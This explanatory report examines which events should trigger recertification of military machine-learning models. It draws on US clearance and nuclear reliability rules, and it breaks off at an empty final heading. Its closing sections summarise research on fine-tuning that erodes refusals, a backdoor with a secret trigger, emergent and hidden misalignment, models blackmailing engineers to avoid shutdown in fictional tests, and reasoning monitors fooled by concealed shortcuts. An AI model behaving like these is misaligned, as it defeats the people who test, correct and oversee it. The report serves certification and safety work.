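# Events that should trigger recertification of a deployed machine-learning model

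## Reportable events for cleared personnel and the comparison with models

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. Armed forces can use such models for tasks such as picking out vehicles in satellite images or summarising reports. Certification is an authorised body's formal decision to allow a specific system to be used for a stated purpose under stated conditions. That decision is based on evidence about the system when it was tested, but the system rarely stays the same. Engineers retrain the model on newer data, the supplier replaces it with another version, operators rewrite its instructions, or a unit takes it somewhere colder or dustier than the test range.

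Recertification is a new certification decision, made on new or re-examined evidence once the authority can no longer rely on the earlier one. A trigger event obliges someone to report what has happened and to ask whether the certificate still holds, which it often will. The choice of trigger events matters especially in nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and equipment that carry a national leader's orders to nuclear forces), because a mistake there could do more harm than almost anywhere else.

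The United States already runs a system of this kind for people with security clearances. Someone who has passed the investigation may later take on debt, be arrested or form new personal ties. The government's rules for such events are detailed and public, which makes them a reasonable place to start.

### Gaps between scheduled examinations

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the examination at fixed intervals. Until recently, the US government reinvestigated holders of Top Secret clearances every five years and Secret clearances every ten. If a problem is equally likely to start on any day, an average of two and a half years passes before a five-year check can reveal it, and five years before a ten-year check can.

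*All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*, a 2021 Department of Defense news story, describes one case. On 31 July the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets defence personnel, received an alert about an arrest warrant for a cleared person. The charges included attempted murder, over an incident the day before. DCSA alerted the person's security manager and law enforcement, and the person lost access. The next scheduled reinvestigation was five and a half years away. DCSA chose this case to advertise a new method, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur, but it does show how long the old system could go between checks.

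The new method is continuous vetting. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases, and of public records, at any time while a person remains eligible. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that DCSA retired the periodic reinvestigation, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. The council put enrolment in continuous vetting at 78 per cent but rated progress on managing risk as poor, because improvements to the checks were late.

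The only requirement still set by the calendar is that cleared contractors submit a new questionnaire every five years. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) justifies this on the ground that automated checks work better when the government has current details directly from the person.

The gap can be wider for models, because they can change much faster than people. A navy that retrained a sonar classifier every month but tested it only once a year would deploy eleven untested versions for each one it tested.

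### Events that cleared people must report

Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (Director of National Intelligence, 2017), in force since 12 June 2017, requires nearly everyone who has access to classified information or holds a sensitive post to report certain events when they happen. Until then, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employees had disclosed such events at their periodic reinvestigations, according to the agency's *Important Information for Security Clearance Holders*.

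Foreign travel has the strictest rule. Before a private trip, cleared personnel must submit an itinerary and normally need approval, and they must report any deviation within five business days of returning. They must also report contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service and any continuing close relationship with a foreign national. Once they have reported such a relationship, they must update the report only if the nature of the contact changes significantly. Other reportable events include arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue and treatment for alcohol or drugs. People with access to more sensitive information have more to report. Holders of Top Secret clearances must also report marriage, a cohabitant, foreign property and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, among other things.

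Cleared people must also alert their agency to a cleared colleague's unexplained affluence, alcohol abuse, criminal conduct or unwillingness to follow rules. A briefing on the directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, explains this duty by noting that after several espionage cases, co-workers recalled unusual behaviour but had not known how to report it, or to whom.

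Many of these events are lawful, and some are happy ones. When an agency learns of a marriage, it must analyse whether the marriage poses a threat to national security and take appropriate action, which may be none. According to ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies*, reporting thresholds vary with the agency and the circumstances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, for example, sets a five-day limit for most reports and adds items such as a change of name and involvement in a civil court action.

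Automated checks have not removed the duty to report. John V. Berry, a lawyer who represents clearance holders, explains why on ClearanceJobs with a hypothetical but ordinary case. A contractor's employee falls more than 120 days behind on several debts and does not report them, reasoning that the government will see them anyway. When the government sees them months later, it questions both the debts and the failure to report them. Prompt disclosure might have settled the matter quickly. A self-report therefore shows that the person was willing to disclose the problem, which no database records.

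### The Personnel Reliability Program

People who handle nuclear weapons, or the codes and equipment for ordering their use, come under a second, closer regime, set out in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended May 2022). A certifying official interviews each candidate, reviews personnel records and takes medical advice before certifying the person for a nuclear post. This official is an officer or civilian with enough personal contact with subordinates to judge their reliability continually. Evaluation continues after certification, both on and off duty. Everyone in the program must report any behaviour or circumstance, their own or another member's, that may affect reliability.

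Only the certifying official can suspend someone. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official may extend it in three-month steps to a year. To decertify someone, the certifying official must determine that the person no longer meets the standard and give the reasons in writing within 15 working days. A reviewing official at a higher level must then approve. Reinstatement requires the approval of the head of the military department or other defence component, followed by the full initial screening.

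Nine suitability factors guide these judgments:

- personal conduct
- emotional, mental and personality disorders
- finances
- criminal conduct
- drug misuse
- alcohol
- sexual harassment and assault
- security violations
- misuse of information technology

Each comes with mitigating conditions, so a debt that arose from a medical emergency, for example, counts for less. The certifying official finally makes "an overall common sense judgment."

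Decertification is mandatory on six grounds: failure to take part in or complete prescribed treatment for alcohol use disorder, involvement in making or selling illegal drugs, any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks, a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder, revocation of the security clearance, and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person. The last ground restores much of the discretion that the other five remove.

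A further provision in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), the service's version of the manual, clearly separates a trigger event from recertification. When a certified person has spent more than 60 days on deployment, temporary duty or leave with no possibility of evaluation, the unit screens the records for the missing period and the certifying official conducts an interview before the person returns to active status. The provision states that "Recertification is not required" in these cases.

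### Four steps from event to status

Under both the directive and the reliability program, someone has a duty to report an event, someone with authority judges how serious it is, and the person's status then changes or stays the same. DCSA (2022) divides continuous vetting in nearly the same way, into alert, assessment, investigation and determination.

A prescription for a sedating drug can be a reportable event for a missile crew member. If the drug could impair critical decisions, medical staff must notify the certifying official immediately, and under Department of the Air Force rules the notice must arrive before the crew member next performs nuclear duty. The official considers the medical advice and may suspend the crew member until the treatment ends. The process involves no accusation, and under the same rules losing certification is not a punishment.

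Cleared personnel only have to recognise a reportable event, which is easy when the event is a debt 121 days overdue. Somebody else, who has less at stake and sees more cases, decides whether it matters. The same division of work would suit models. The engineer who retrains a model should not also have to decide whether the change is material, meaning large enough that the existing certificate no longer covers the system.

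Reports and alerts also take work to process. In the spring quarter of 2026, the Performance Accountability Council recorded a rise in DCSA's inventory of background investigations from 101,000 to 121,000, and named follow-up on continuous vetting alerts as one of the causes. A certifying authority for models could build up a similar backlog if its list of trigger events were too long.

### Limits of the comparison

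Both sets of rules govern people and neither lists events for models, so the trigger events proposed below are based on a comparison with these rules. The four steps apply fairly well to models, but several of the assumptions behind them do not.

A model cannot report changes to itself, because no directive binds it and a model with new weights normally has no copy of the old ones for comparison. The duty has to fall on people, whether the engineers who maintain the model, the company that supplies it or the operators who see its output. Software can help them much as record checks help DCSA. A hash, a short code computed from the file of weights, will in practice change whenever any weight changes, so routinely comparing hashes would reveal an unannounced replacement. For a model, however, nothing replaces the evidence that an agency gets from an employee's candour. When an employee hides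 an arrest, the concealment is evidence about the person who holds the clearance. If a contractor hides a retraining, the agency learns about the contractor, but the model may be no better or worse for it.

Advance notice, however, is easier to get for models than for cleared personnel, because a model's owner schedules most of the changes to it, while events such as arrests are rarely planned. The travel rule, which requires a plan on file, approval before departure and a report of any deviation, is therefore the better pattern for models. The Security Executive Agent lets agencies define conditions under which a traveller needs no prior approval, and agencies may keep lists of pre-approved countries. An authority could accept routine changes to a model in advance on similar terms. This approach fails when an outside supplier alters a model without telling its customers, because the owner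 then learns of the change only afterwards and perhaps by accident, as an agency does with an arrest.

An event such as bankruptcy affects one officer, and the unit can put another certified person in the post. An update pushed to a whole fleet changes every copy of the model, so a fault can appear in all of them at once, and suspending the model's certificate would empty every post it fills. Nuclear procedure also relies on differences between people. The Department of Defense manual forbids a two-person team in which both members hold only interim certification, presumably so that a fully vetted partner can catch the other's mistakes. Two copies of one model given the same input are likely to make the same mistake, so pairing them adds little protection.

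The largest difference is that retraining produces new weights and so replaces the thing the authority certified. A bankruptcy or an undisclosed bank account is mostly evidence about the same person the government investigated. The mitigating conditions depend on that continuity. An isolated offence long ago weighs less because the same person has since behaved well for years. After retraining, the good record comes from the earlier model, and testing is needed to determine how much of it carries over. Some events do alter a person, such as taking a sedating drug or experiencing psychological trauma, and the reliability program deals with both.

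### Changes and new knowledge

Trigger events for models fall into two classes. Some change the system or its use, such as retraining, a new version from the supplier, a rewritten instruction, an added sensor, or a move to another theatre or a more serious task. Others provide new information about an unchanged system, as when a laboratory finds an input that makes the model fail or another service has an accident with an identical copy.

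After a change, the certificate may have been sound when it was issued, and the authority has to ask whether the old evidence still describes the system and its current use. A newly discovered flaw that was already present during the tests means the certificate may have been wrong from the start. An owner can often undo a change by restoring the earlier version, which the authority examined, but this doesn't fix a flaw that version already had.

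A change of use is easy to overlook because the model may be identical. Under the personnel reliability program, the new certifying official must interview anyone who moves to another nuclear post, and certification lapses when someone moves to a post outside the program. The Department of Defense also grades posts by what they involve. Guarding a weapon is a "controlled" position, while a position with the power to cause a launch is "critical" and requires a higher clearance. By the same reasoning, certifying a model to sort maintenance reports does not support using it to warn of a missile attack, even if its weights are unchanged.

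Some cases belong to both classes. If an adversary repaints its vehicles, for example, the model has not changed, and nobody has anything to report until errors begin to mount. The errors are new knowledge, but a change in the conditions of use caused them. The report should record both, because the likely remedy is retraining, which is itself a trigger event.

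## What a certificate covers

Judging whether a change to a system is material requires a record of what the authority approved. Suppose a technician moves an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures, to a newer processor. The move is a trigger event if the certificate lists the processor, but if it lists only "classifier, version 3", the system still fits the description and there is nothing to report.

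The certified configuration is the exact set of weights, code, settings, hardware, inputs and conditions of use that the authority examined and approved. Nuclear forces already apply this idea to ordinary equipment. The U.S. Air Force, for example, treats certain items as certified without a separate examination, but only while they are unmodified, in their intended operating environment and used according to approved technical data.

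### The parts of a certified configuration

The record for a machine-learning model needs nine parts: weights, code, numerical precision and hardware, prompts and settings, sensors and preprocessing, tools, intended use, operating conditions, and trained operators.

A hash is enough to identify the weights. The authority should also keep a record of the training data, even though the running system no longer uses them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the complex way a model's output depends on its training data as one reason particular test results are hard to generalise. The code loads the weights, performs the calculation and turns the result into a label or a sentence. It includes libraries, which are ready-made software from other developers, so a library update changes the configuration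 even if the model's developer has edited nothing.

Numerical precision is the number of digits the computer keeps for each value. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model smaller and faster, and the rounding changes the weights slightly. Hardware can also change the results, because processors differ in the order in which they add numbers, and the order affects rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101. A large model may perform billions of additions for a single output. The discrepancies are usually tiny, but a classifier that reports a label only at a score of 0.80 or more would report it at 0.801 and not at 0.799.

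That threshold is one of the settings. For a language model, the settings include the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The prompts include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request. Preprocessing is any change made to a sensor's data before the model receives it, such as cropping an image or adjusting its brightness. It belongs in the record because small changes in input can alter a model's output, as the guidebook also notes. Tools are other programs that the model can operate, such as a database search, and the record should state what each one allows the model to do.

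Intended use covers the task, the people who receive the output and the decisions they may base on it. Operating conditions include season, weather, workload and the equipment an adversary is using. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) defines "environment" more broadly, as surrounding circumstances and influences of every kind, and includes human error among adverse environments.

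Operators are on this list because a realistic test measures a person and a model together. Officers who have learned to open the original image before accepting a label will catch errors that others would pass on. Nuclear forces have long certified people along with machines. A directive that the Department of Defense replaced in 2024 required the certification of procedures, personnel, hardware, software and facilities before any nuclear operation. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) still defines a nuclear weapon system to include its procedures and personnel. Under an older Air Force standard, *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, the command should examine the effect of a modification on its people's training and qualifications after the change is made.

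### The Air Force manual on nuclear weapon software

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020, amended August 2022) contains probably the strictest public example of a certified configuration. It mainly concerns Critical Signals, the actions and messages that ready a nuclear weapon for use or return it to a safe state. They include the signals to prearm, arm, launch and release a weapon, and the Safing Command. Software is "nuclear critical" if it can start or alter a Critical Signal or block a Safing Command.

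The Air Force's definition of software includes any script, external parameter, configuration file or data file that affects what a weapon system does. A file of model weights is a data file, and a system prompt works much like a configuration file, so both would presumably count as software.

Software that the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy has qualified for its own equipment needs no Air Force certification, provided that the operating and development environments are identical to the original ones. Those environments include the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), so a different clock rate alone would remove the exemption. Under the same rule, a navy could rely on an army's certificate for a model only if it used the army's processors and supporting software as well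 as the model's weights.

### Three levels of re-verification

The Air Force Safety Center, which certifies the safety of nuclear weapon system designs, chooses among three levels of verification after a change.

Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) is the most demanding of the three. A team that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer checks that the software performs its authorised functions and does nothing else. The team also looks for sabotage, using its own procedures. Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) requires an equally independent team, which checks only that the software meets its safety requirements and assumes that any fault is accidental. Nuclear Safety Regression Testing repeats selected earlier tests to check that an update elsewhere has not disturbed the Critical Signals. The developer may carry out these tests.

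For both NSCCA and NSATE, the team must keep its test methods from the developer. For at least three years, the developer may not hire a former team member to work on the same program. This secrecy would be even more useful for models, because a developer who obtained the test images could train on them, and a high score would then mean little. The team should finish by rebuilding the software from its source code and comparing the result, bit for bit, with the version the developer delivered.

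The main changes that call for each level are as follows.

| What changes | Verification |
|---|---|
| Software that starts, alters or validates a Critical Signal, or that shares memory with such software | NSCCA |
| Software that carries targeting data within the aircraft or missile | NSATE |
| The processor, or the tools that build the software | Whichever of NSCCA or NSATE the component normally needs, with a focus on the effects of the move |
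| Nothing in the source code of nuclear critical software, but an update requires a rebuild | Regression testing, with evidence that the result is identical to the certified version |
| Non-critical software that sends data or commands to software affecting Critical Signals | Regression testing |
| Several uncertified components, perhaps over several releases, which together could affect Critical Signals | Regression testing |

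A rebuild with the same tools gets the least scrutiny because the developer can show that the product is identical. A new compiler may produce different machine instructions, and a new processor may run instructions differently, so critical software goes back to an independent team even though its source code is unchanged. The equivalent changes for a model are converting it to lower precision and moving it to another graphics processor, though engineers might well describe either as running the same model.

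The rule on combined changes lets the Safety Center consider several releases together. Reviewing each release separately can miss cumulative change, because ten releases may each differ only slightly from the one before while the tenth differs a great deal from the first. Considering them together also helps with the statistical problem of repeated small changes. A change to one component can also affect its neighbours, so when modified software needs an NSCCA, the team must analyse every component that interfaces with it, including unchanged ones.

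### Complete releases and continuous delivery

The U.S. Air Force certifies each software release as a whole. The Safety Center may reject a partial release with known defects, even if the program office promises to fix them later. Units may use only certified configurations in operations, and a bit-for-bit comparison is one accepted way to prove that the operational copy matches the certified one.

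Developers must also design the software so that it cannot modify its own instructions or those of any other application. This rule might not cover a model that continues to learn in service, because the weights it rewrites are arguably data rather than instructions. The rule against operating uncertified configurations would still apply, because the weights would no longer match the certified file after the first update.

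Other requirements would probably keep current models out of nuclear critical software. Source code should be intelligible and easy to audit, even if another program generated it. The software must also run from the same memory layout every time, which rules out just-in-time compilation (translating code while the program runs). A programmer could write a model in C, one of the approved languages, but its behaviour would depend mostly on its weights. Computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the Department of Defense, and individual weights generally have no straightforward meaning for an auditor to check.

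The 2022 amendment added rules on continuous delivery, in which developers release frequent updates through a largely automated process. The Air Force forbids this for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent team. Other software in the same weapon system may be updated this way if it cannot influence the critical software. The critical software may send status information over a one-way link but must not accept data or commands in return. Regression tests must run automatically on every release, and the program office should not cut them to meet a deadline. Once the Safety Center and the independent team have accepted such a design, the office can update the non-critical software without a new certification each time.

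Even under this arrangement, the Safety Center may require a new NSCCA or NSATE for unchanged critical software because changes to the software around it have accumulated. The Air Force will not certify components of nuclear critical software individually, because components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. Models could have the same problem. A certified classifier might keep its weights for three years while engineers replace every program that feeds it images or displays its labels.

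The manual does not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence. In June 2025 the Safety Center brought together more than 80 specialists for three days to rewrite it, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*. One aim was to keep up with emerging technology, though the announcement did not name machine learning. The Air Force expected to publish the new edition later that year, but in July 2026 its publications site still carried the 2020 edition with the 2022 amendment, and no newer one appears to be public. The existing text cites the directive that the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) cancelled.

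### A hypothetical watch-floor tool

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that artificial intelligence will enter nuclear command and control first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Such a tool might combine two models. An image classifier would label each track, a series of sensor detections that appear to come from one object. A language model from an outside supplier would then draft a summary of the tracks for the officer on duty on the watch floor, a room where officers monitor sensor reports around the clock.

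The tool and its details are invented, but a certificate for a real one could set out its configuration in much the same way.

| Part | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One file, identified by its hash | A dated version; the supplier holds the file |
| Code | Labelling program, version 4.1, with listed libraries | Drafting program, version 2.0, with listed libraries |
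| Precision and hardware | 16-bit numbers on one named graphics processor | As the supplier declares in the contract |
| Prompts and settings | Shows a label at a score of 0.80 or more, otherwise "unknown" | One-page system prompt; temperature of zero |
| Sensors and preprocessing | Two named infrared satellite sensors; images cropped to 128 by 128 pixels | Labels, scores and track data as text; no images |
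| Tools | None | Read-only search of the log of past tracks |
| Intended use | Suggest one of four labels: missile, aircraft, satellite or debris | Draft a summary for the officer to check before sending it on |
| Operating conditions | Regions and seasons covered by the tests | Up to 40 tracks an hour, in English |
| Trained operators | Officers who have learned to open the image behind every "missile" label | Officers who have learned to check each draft against the track list |

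The owner can verify the classifier's part of this record by hashing its weights. For the language model, the owner has to rely on the supplier's word that the dated version is still in service.

DAFMAN 91-119 might not apply to the watch-floor tool. Its criteria cover software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release or authorise a weapon, or to monitor its use, along with software that interfaces with it. Aircraft mission-planning software is exempt because a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system and thereby supplies the human intent. The watch-floor tool sends nothing to a weapon, and an officer reads everything it produces. But the officer may rely heavily on the label and the summary to judge whether an attack is under way. The Federation of American Scientists names two relevant hazards: automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily,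 and hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Even if the manual does not bind the tool's owner, its way of defining a configuration would be worth adopting.

### Whether every edit becomes a trigger

One objection is that such a strict boundary makes every edit a trigger event. Suppose the watch-floor tool receives a security patch every month, and its engineers retrain the classifier and revise the system prompt once a quarter. Counted separately, these changes make 20 events a year. If each required a three-month examination, one year's changes would take five years to examine. The owner would soon put off security patches, and the engineers might stop reporting small edits, which would leave the tool less safe than under a looser rule.

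The objection assumes that every trigger event leads to the same response, but the authority may be able to settle many reports in a few minutes. The U.S. Air Force combines a strict definition of software with responses that range from repeating existing tests to an independent search for sabotage. It also exempts some minor changes. For certain test equipment, an update does not require a new NSATE if it changes only the constants that set the limits of a test. Similarly, correcting a spelling mistake in the tool's display code could require only a record and an automated test.

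A looser boundary would just let the engineer who made an edit decide whether it matters, often with no duty to tell anyone. Reporting every change takes little work if software compares the running configuration with the certified one and drafts the report.

However, graded responses are harder to design for models than for ordinary software. The Air Force decides how much regression testing to do by tracing which sections of the software have changed and what they interact with. That works well when a programmer edits one function out of a thousand. But when engineers retrain the classifier, nearly every weight may change a little, and nobody can trace most of those changes to particular labels. The size of the edit is a poor guide for prompts too, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. The right response to these changes depends on evidence about how much they alter behaviour.

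## Retraining and fine-tuning

To train a model, engineers usually start with random weights. They feed the model a small batch of labelled examples, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this thousands of times or more. Then they pick one saved version and test it on examples they kept out of training.

The weights that training produces depend on the data, the training recipe and chance. The recipe includes the model's architecture, the size of each weight adjustment and the number of passes through the data. The main source of chance is the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

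### Four ways to change the weights

The simplest case is retraining on fresh data with the same procedure. *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2023) describes the ideal as rerunning every training step on a new dataset, which changes the weights but not the code.

Retraining with an altered recipe changes more than retraining on new data with the same recipe, but can easily be mistaken for it. *Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance* (Chen, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a retraining system for target recognition at sea, built by engineers at General Atomics, a maker of military drones. Developers launch many training runs in parallel, with different settings, image alterations and subsets of the data, and release the best result. A program office might log that as routine retraining even though both the data and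 the recipe have changed.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set that modifies their effect. If engineers keep the additional set in a separate file, the hash of the original file stays the same while the model's behaviour changes, so the certificate has to cover both files.

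A model can also keep learning while in use. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Navy prototype intended for tracking on the decks of aircraft carriers. Each classifier has a reserved set of weights and an active set that changes with incoming data. The system copies the active set over the reserved one only if the active set meets the safety and performance standards and the reserved set either fails them or does worse. A human supervisor must also approve the change, unless someone has switched that requirement off.

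In the Navy team's tests on images of rotated digits, retraining kept the prototype's accuracy up when the rotation changed slowly but made little difference when it changed quickly. The main danger of retraining is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The prototype guards against this with a stored set of test images. It cannot measure its accuracy on live images because they are unlabelled, so it relies on indirect signs of confidence.

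### Equal accuracy and unequal behaviour

Suppose every missile in a training set has a bright plume and happens to appear against cold northern ground. One model might learn to rely on the plume and another on the cold background. Both would score the same on test images from the same collection, and the difference would show only when a missile appeared over a warm desert.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The test score gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the engineers get.

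Researchers, most of them at Google, trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

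Pairs of copies also gave different answers on 16 per cent of the ordinary images. This is only a rough guide to how many new errors a replacement could introduce, because a real retraining changes the data as well as the seed. If the old and new models are equally accurate, the new one fixes as many errors as it introduces, so new errors can make up at most half of the disagreements, or 8 images in every 100. The true number is lower, because on some images both copies were wrong in different ways. An owner who looked only at average accuracy would not notice these new errors.

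Larger models with more prior training did better. Thirty versions of one such model, which differed only in their final stage of training, disagreed on 6.4 per cent of ordinary images but still disagreed on 25 per cent of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a medical system intended for real use. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random start of the last training stage. Performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two versions had confidence scores that were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If retraining shifts the watch-floor classifier's scores, the 0.80 threshold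 will let through a different set of labels.

### Safety behaviour lost in fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malicious software. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how much of this training survives fine-tuning. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The figures below are the share of replies with the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning.

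| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant, none openly harmful, 10 passes | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, 1 pass | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set, 1 pass | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

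Watch-floor staff are unlikely to ask for malicious software, but the experiment matters because fine-tuning on ordinary datasets changed behaviour unrelated to those datasets. A test of the new task alone would have missed the change. The first attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, so a rule based on the amount of computation used, like the EU's threshold for modified general-purpose models, would not catch a change of this kind.

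Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals to the Alpaca dataset helped only partly, leaving GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate at about 20 per cent. Qi and colleagues also built a version with a hidden trigger. It gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2 per cent of the harmful instructions as written, but to 63.3 per cent when three secret words followed them. Such a model would probably pass routine tests, and inspecting the training data may not expose the sabotage either. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites an earlier attack that encoded harmful requests and answers so that each training example looked innocent.

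The problem also occurs in models newer than those of 2023. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness rose substantially in three newer open models after they were fine-tuned for one pass over the Dolly dataset. Removing selected weights before fine-tuning made the rise smaller.

The random seed can also affect how safe a fine-tuned model is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled more of 440 unsafe requests than the original model had. In the most extreme case, the share fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 per cent depending on the seed, with the same data and settings. Approving a fine-tuning recipe therefore doesn't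 remove the need to test the weights from each run.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less damage. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce harmful answers to harmless questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of eight questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned (harmful in ways its developers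 never intended), compared with none of the original model's. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

The team calls this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for a class. The researchers suspect the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

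Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment with different data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found it after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four large models tested in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

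The largest replication, Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), had more mixed results. It confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned on both seeds, and three others did so on one. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team chose its eight questions because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6 per cent.

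Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. In five of the seven runs in which an open model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier saved version that had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In both runs of one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe version came at step 8 of 40. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping works in general, because a smaller model in their experiments kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun to appear. On either view, the training recipe should include the length of training, and an increase from 8 steps to 40 should not be treated as a minor change.

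Standard tests can also miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the usual questions. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when the researchers told it to format its answers like the code in the training data. Models trained entirely on insecure code also kept some of this hidden behaviour after further training on 10,000 good examples.

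None of these experiments used military data, and a contractor is unlikely to train a model on bad answers deliberately. However, the owner of the watch-floor tool could fine-tune its language model on ten years of watch logs, some of which contain subtle mistakes. A general safety test would probably use ordinary questions, while every request on duty would look like the training data. The tests should therefore include harmless and difficult requests in the format of the logs.

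### Repairs and penalties that mislead the tester

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the obvious response to a fault found in testing, training the model on similar cases, improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. The work, done at Anthropic, addressed a fault that earlier models had shown in fictional dilemmas, where some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

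According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of Anthropic's research, training a model on good responses alone reduced its blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, while including the ethical reasoning in the same responses reduced it to 3 per cent. A better score on the test that exposed a fault is weak evidence of a repair, so a certifying authority needs to test the retrained model on cases that the developer has not seen. The U.S. Air Force keeps an independent team's test methods from the developer for the same reason.

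A training mistake can also undermine monitoring. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of problems. If a developer accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model could learn to take them without mentioning them, and anyone who judged the new version by its reasoning would think it had improved. If a certificate relies on this monitoring, a change to the training rewards or penalties calls into question both the model and the method used to check it.

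### How armed forces retrain vision models

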